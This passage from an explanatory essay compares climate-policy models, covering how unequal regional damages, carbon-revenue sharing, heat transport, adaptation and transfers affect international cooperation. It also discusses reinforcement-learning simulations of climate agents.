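Three of the six regions would do better with no agreement than with one that lacks transfers, but every region gains when transfers are included. Eyckmans and Tulkens also checked all 62 smaller groups that could break away and cooperate among themselves, and every group does better in the full agreement, though sometimes only slightly. The five regions other than Japan, for example, gain only 0.04% from including Japan.

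China loses most from cooperation without transfers, even though its damage coefficient is higher than every other region's except the rest of the world's. Its emissions are cheap to cut, so the cooperative plan requires large cuts from it. Giving every region the same damage coefficient would therefore not remove the need for transfers. The former Soviet Union combines cheap abatement with low damages, the reverse of the pattern that lets a coalition hold together without payments.

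Eyckmans and Tulkens find that self-interested policy alone achieves about 70% of the possible gain over doing nothing, and they suggest that climate change may be more a problem of domestic policy than of international coordination. Nordhaus and Yang had found that self-interest achieved only an eighth of the gain. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two studies treat small countries. Eyckmans and Tulkens let the rest of the world, with more than half of all consumption, act as one government, so their 70% figure includes the effect of a great deal of cooperation that does not exist. Nordhaus and Yang divided the region's benefits among the many countries in it.

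Timing is another problem. The world consumes less under the cooperative policy than under the self-interested one until 2100, so there is no gain to share for a century, and regions cannot borrow against the later benefits. Meanwhile, the rest of the world, which includes most of the poorest countries, would have to pay China, the former Soviet Union and even the United States. Eyckmans and Tulkens reply that the treaty should be compared with no treaty at all, which would leave the poor countries even worse off.

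The rule also fails if a region gains from warming. The cold region in the original example has a marginal damage of −0.5, so its share of the gain is −12.5%. It would end up at −4.5, worse than the −2.25 it gets without an agreement. This problem does not arise in RICE because warming harms every region in that model.

### A carbon budget that every government prefers

Llavador, Roemer and Stoerk (2025), in *Ratcheting up Paris*, use shares of marginal damage in a different way and get payments that flow in the opposite direction. In their model, 154 countries agree unanimously on a limit for world emissions. A single carbon price keeps emissions within the limit, and the countries divide the revenue. Each government wants the limit that maximises its share of the revenue minus its own climate damage:

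> government's payoff = revenue share × world carbon revenue − damage to its own country

If each country's share of carbon revenue equals its share of the harm from an extra tonne of emissions (2% of the revenue for 2% of the harm, for example), every country faces the same ratio of revenue to harm as the world as a whole. All governments therefore want the same emissions limit, even though their damages are very different. Llavador and colleagues prove that one such agreement exists as long as carbon revenue rises ever more slowly, and eventually falls, as the limit is relaxed.

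With damages, abatement costs and incomes taken from published estimates, the countries agree to hold warming to 1.51 °C at a carbon price of $320 a tonne. The price raises $7 trillion a year. About a third of that, equal to 0.76% of world output, crosses borders, mostly from richer to poorer countries. Most net payers give up less than 2% of their GDP, while some recipients gain as much as 8%.

Vulnerable countries pay in Eyckmans and Tulkens's model but receive money in Llavador and colleagues' model because the two models assume different rights. Unequal damages therefore do not settle who should pay whom. Eyckmans and Tulkens start from what each region would get if nobody cooperated. Emitters owe nothing in that situation, so countries that want lower emissions have to pay emitters to cut them. Llavador and colleagues assume that every emitter already pays into a common fund.

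The fund explains much of the optimism in the result. The government's payoff includes carbon revenue and climate damage but not the income that its economy loses when emissions fall. Llavador and colleagues call this altruism, although ignoring that income is not clearly generous to anyone in particular. The result barely changes when they give the income 3.5% of its normal weight, but when they give it much more, the countries can agree only if some accept a negative share of the revenue, which amounts to a penalty.

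The agreement is also stricter than an efficient policy, which in the same model would allow 1.86 °C of warming at a carbon price of $137. The governments go further partly because a tighter limit raises the price of carbon and so the revenue, much as oil producers restrict supply to raise the price of oil.

Llavador and colleagues deliberately leave out the decision to take part, so no country in their model compares the agreement with staying outside it. They impose unanimity because international agreements require consent. Their model shows that governments with very unequal damages can want the same target if the revenue shares are right, but it does not explain why a government that would pay more than it receives should join.

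The four-region example gives the same result if the regions split the cost of abatement in proportion to their benefits. The vulnerable region and both middle regions then prefer total abatement of 16 units, the cooperative level. The cold region would rather have no abatement, because it loses 8 from 16 units and its negative share of the cost brings it a payment of only 4. Llavador and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming, as Eyckmans and Tulkens do, that warming harms every country.

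### Two regions that exchange heat

In the models so far, a region's losses depend on the global mean temperature. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* lets warming in one region cause losses in another. Its model divides the world at 30 degrees north into the North and the Tropic-South. Air and moisture carry heat from the Tropic-South to the North, which eases the heat in the Tropic-South and speeds up warming in the North. By 2100, the temperature has risen over 2 °C more in the North than in the Tropic-South.

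Warming in the North then harms the South. It melts more land ice, which raises the sea along tropical coasts. It also thaws frozen ground, which releases carbon, and makes a tipping point more likely. In the model, this tipping point is a weakening of the Atlantic's overturning circulation that gradually reduces output in both regions by 15% over 50 years. The Tropic-South therefore has a reason to care about Arctic temperatures, even if the Arctic benefits from warming.

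Here are the carbon taxes that the model recommends for its first year, in dollars per tonne of carbon (dividing by 3.67 gives the price per tonne of carbon dioxide):

| | North | Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, no tipping risk | 198 | 137 |
| Self-interest, no tipping risk | 90 | 67 |
| Planner, with tipping risk | 454 | 318 |
| Self-interest, with tipping risk | 185 | 152 |

The planner sets different taxes in the two regions because moving capital between them is costly. *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon* (2023) finds that a self-interested region's best tax equals its domestic cost of carbon until it has cut all its emissions. After that, further harm raises the domestic cost, but the region has no emissions left to cut.

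With the tipping risk included, the self-interested taxes are 41% and 48% of the planner's. These shares are much higher than the 4% in Nordhaus and Yang's model, but this model has only two governments. Two identical regions acting alone would each set a tax half as high as the planner's, which is close to these results, so differences in damage between the two regions seem to have little effect on the gap between the self-interested taxes and the planner's.

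The tipping point takes the same percentage of output from both regions, so it is also a rare test of adding a uniform loss to regional ones. It more than doubles every tax in the table, but the self-interested taxes do not move closer to the planner's. They are 45% and 49% of the planner's taxes without the tipping risk, and slightly less with it. A common danger gives each region a stronger reason to abate but leaves the incentive to free-ride roughly unchanged. Because the regions in this model cannot negotiate, the test does not show whether a common danger would help them reach an agreement.

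Leaving out the movement of heat between regions lowers the planner's initial tax by about 13% in both regions, mainly because the modeled North is then cooler, which makes the tipping point seem less likely. When the model has no tipping risk, leaving out heat movement has little effect on the planner's tax. When regions act in their own interest, the omission makes the North's tax too low and the Tropic-South's slightly too high.

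### When regions can buy protection

The same model allows each region to spend money on adaptation, which reduces only its own losses. With the tipping risk included, the initial taxes per tonne of carbon are:

| | North | Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, no adaptation | 855 | 601 |
| Planner, with adaptation | 454 | 318 |
| Self-interest, no adaptation | 400 | 299 |
| Self-interest, with adaptation | 185 | 152 |

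Adaptation roughly halves all four taxes. The ratio between self-interested and cooperative taxes changes much less, as in the earlier example where every region halved its losses. But the amount at stake in a negotiation shrinks. In the North, the gap between the two taxes falls from $455 to $269.

Regions also adapt more when they do not cooperate, because they expect a hotter world. This could make failed negotiations harder to restart, since regions that have already adapted have less to gain from an agreement.

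The effect on unanimity is worse if only some regions can protect themselves. In the earlier example of four regions with equal damages, suppose that one region halves its losses. A unit of abatement is now worth 0.5 to that region and 1 to each of the others, so full cooperation requires 3.5 units from each region. The protected region would get 0.9 from the agreement and 1.6 without it, so it would refuse to sign, even though all four regions started with the same damage curve. A payment of 0.25 from each of the others would persuade it to sign, and each of them gains almost 5 from the agreement.

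*Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* probably understates how unequal protection would be. It assumes that a given level of adaptation costs the same share of output in both regions, and the Tropic-South, which would suffer more from warming, adapts more. The paper notes that air conditioning has sharply reduced heat deaths in the United States but remains rare in much of India. If rich regions can protect themselves and poor ones cannot, the countries best able to pay for an agreement may need it least.

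### Learning agents with unequal damages

The economic models above calculate each region's best plan. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) instead let agents learn by trial and error. Their study comes closest to testing how unequal damages affect learned behaviour.

The simulation is very simple. It tracks the excess carbon in the air, each agent's economic output and each agent's stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Every year, an agent can halve its economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both, or do neither. Carbon reduces each agent's output in proportion to a damage weight. A run succeeds if the world reaches a state with no excess carbon and ever-growing output, and fails if carbon rises too high or output falls too low.

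Each agent learns separately, and its reward grows as it moves away from the limits on carbon and output. With equal damage weights, groups of six and eight agents succeeded in 93% and 94% of runs after long training, even when they started with different levels of output.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues then reduced the damage weight of one agent in a pair, keeping the same reward formula for both. The less affected agent collected more reward, but the pair reached the good outcome less often. When its weight fell from 1 to 0.25, the agent behaved much like one rewarded only for its own output. In a separate test, pairs that included an agent with that output-only reward reached the good outcome in about 7% of runs.

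This is the best experimental evidence so far that equal damages help cooperation, but it is weak because the change reduced total damage as well as making it unequal. Raising the other agent's weight to 1.75 would have kept the sum of the two weights the same and shown whether the distribution matters on its own.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also offer poor learning as an alternative explanation to selfishness. An agent whose output hardly responds to carbon gets little information about the harm carbon does, so it may never learn that cutting emissions would increase its reward. Real governments can learn this from climate scientists. To separate poor learning from self-interest, a modeller could calculate the less affected agent's best plan and check whether the trained agent follows it.

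The agents could not negotiate or pay each other, either. In the four-region example, unequal damages prevent agreement only as long as the regions that gain cannot compensate those that lose. The experiment therefore leaves out transfers, the remedy that Finus and McGinty find most effective. The reward formula also gives agents direct credit for low carbon, so even those with equal damages had a shared environmental goal built in. Their high success rate is therefore poor evidence that self-interested regions would cooperate.

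The JUSTICE model in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* has much more realistic damages because it uses the regional equations of RICE50+. The twelve learning agents that run the simulated world all receive the same reward, based on global temperature and world output. An agent is therefore rewarded for improving the world total even at its own region's expense, and it gains nothing from free-riding.

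The paper acknowledges that this assumes cooperation and that real countries are likely to put their own interests first. Its results show only how a cooperating world might divide the work. The agents found 22 policies that trade off warming against output. One compromise policy spread emissions across regions more evenly than the standard RICE50+ policy, even though nobody had told the agents to value equality. A government would still want to know whether its own people gained or lost from that division.

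Individual rewards would be easy to add, according to the paper. Each agent would then maximise its own region's output, and a modeller could compare results under the model's regional damages with results under a uniform curve that causes the same total loss. JUSTICE does not yet include negotiation or transfers between regions, so the first runs would measure only how unequal damages change self-interested abatement. Adding transfers would show whether learning agents can find the kind of bargain that keeps the four unlike regions cooperating.
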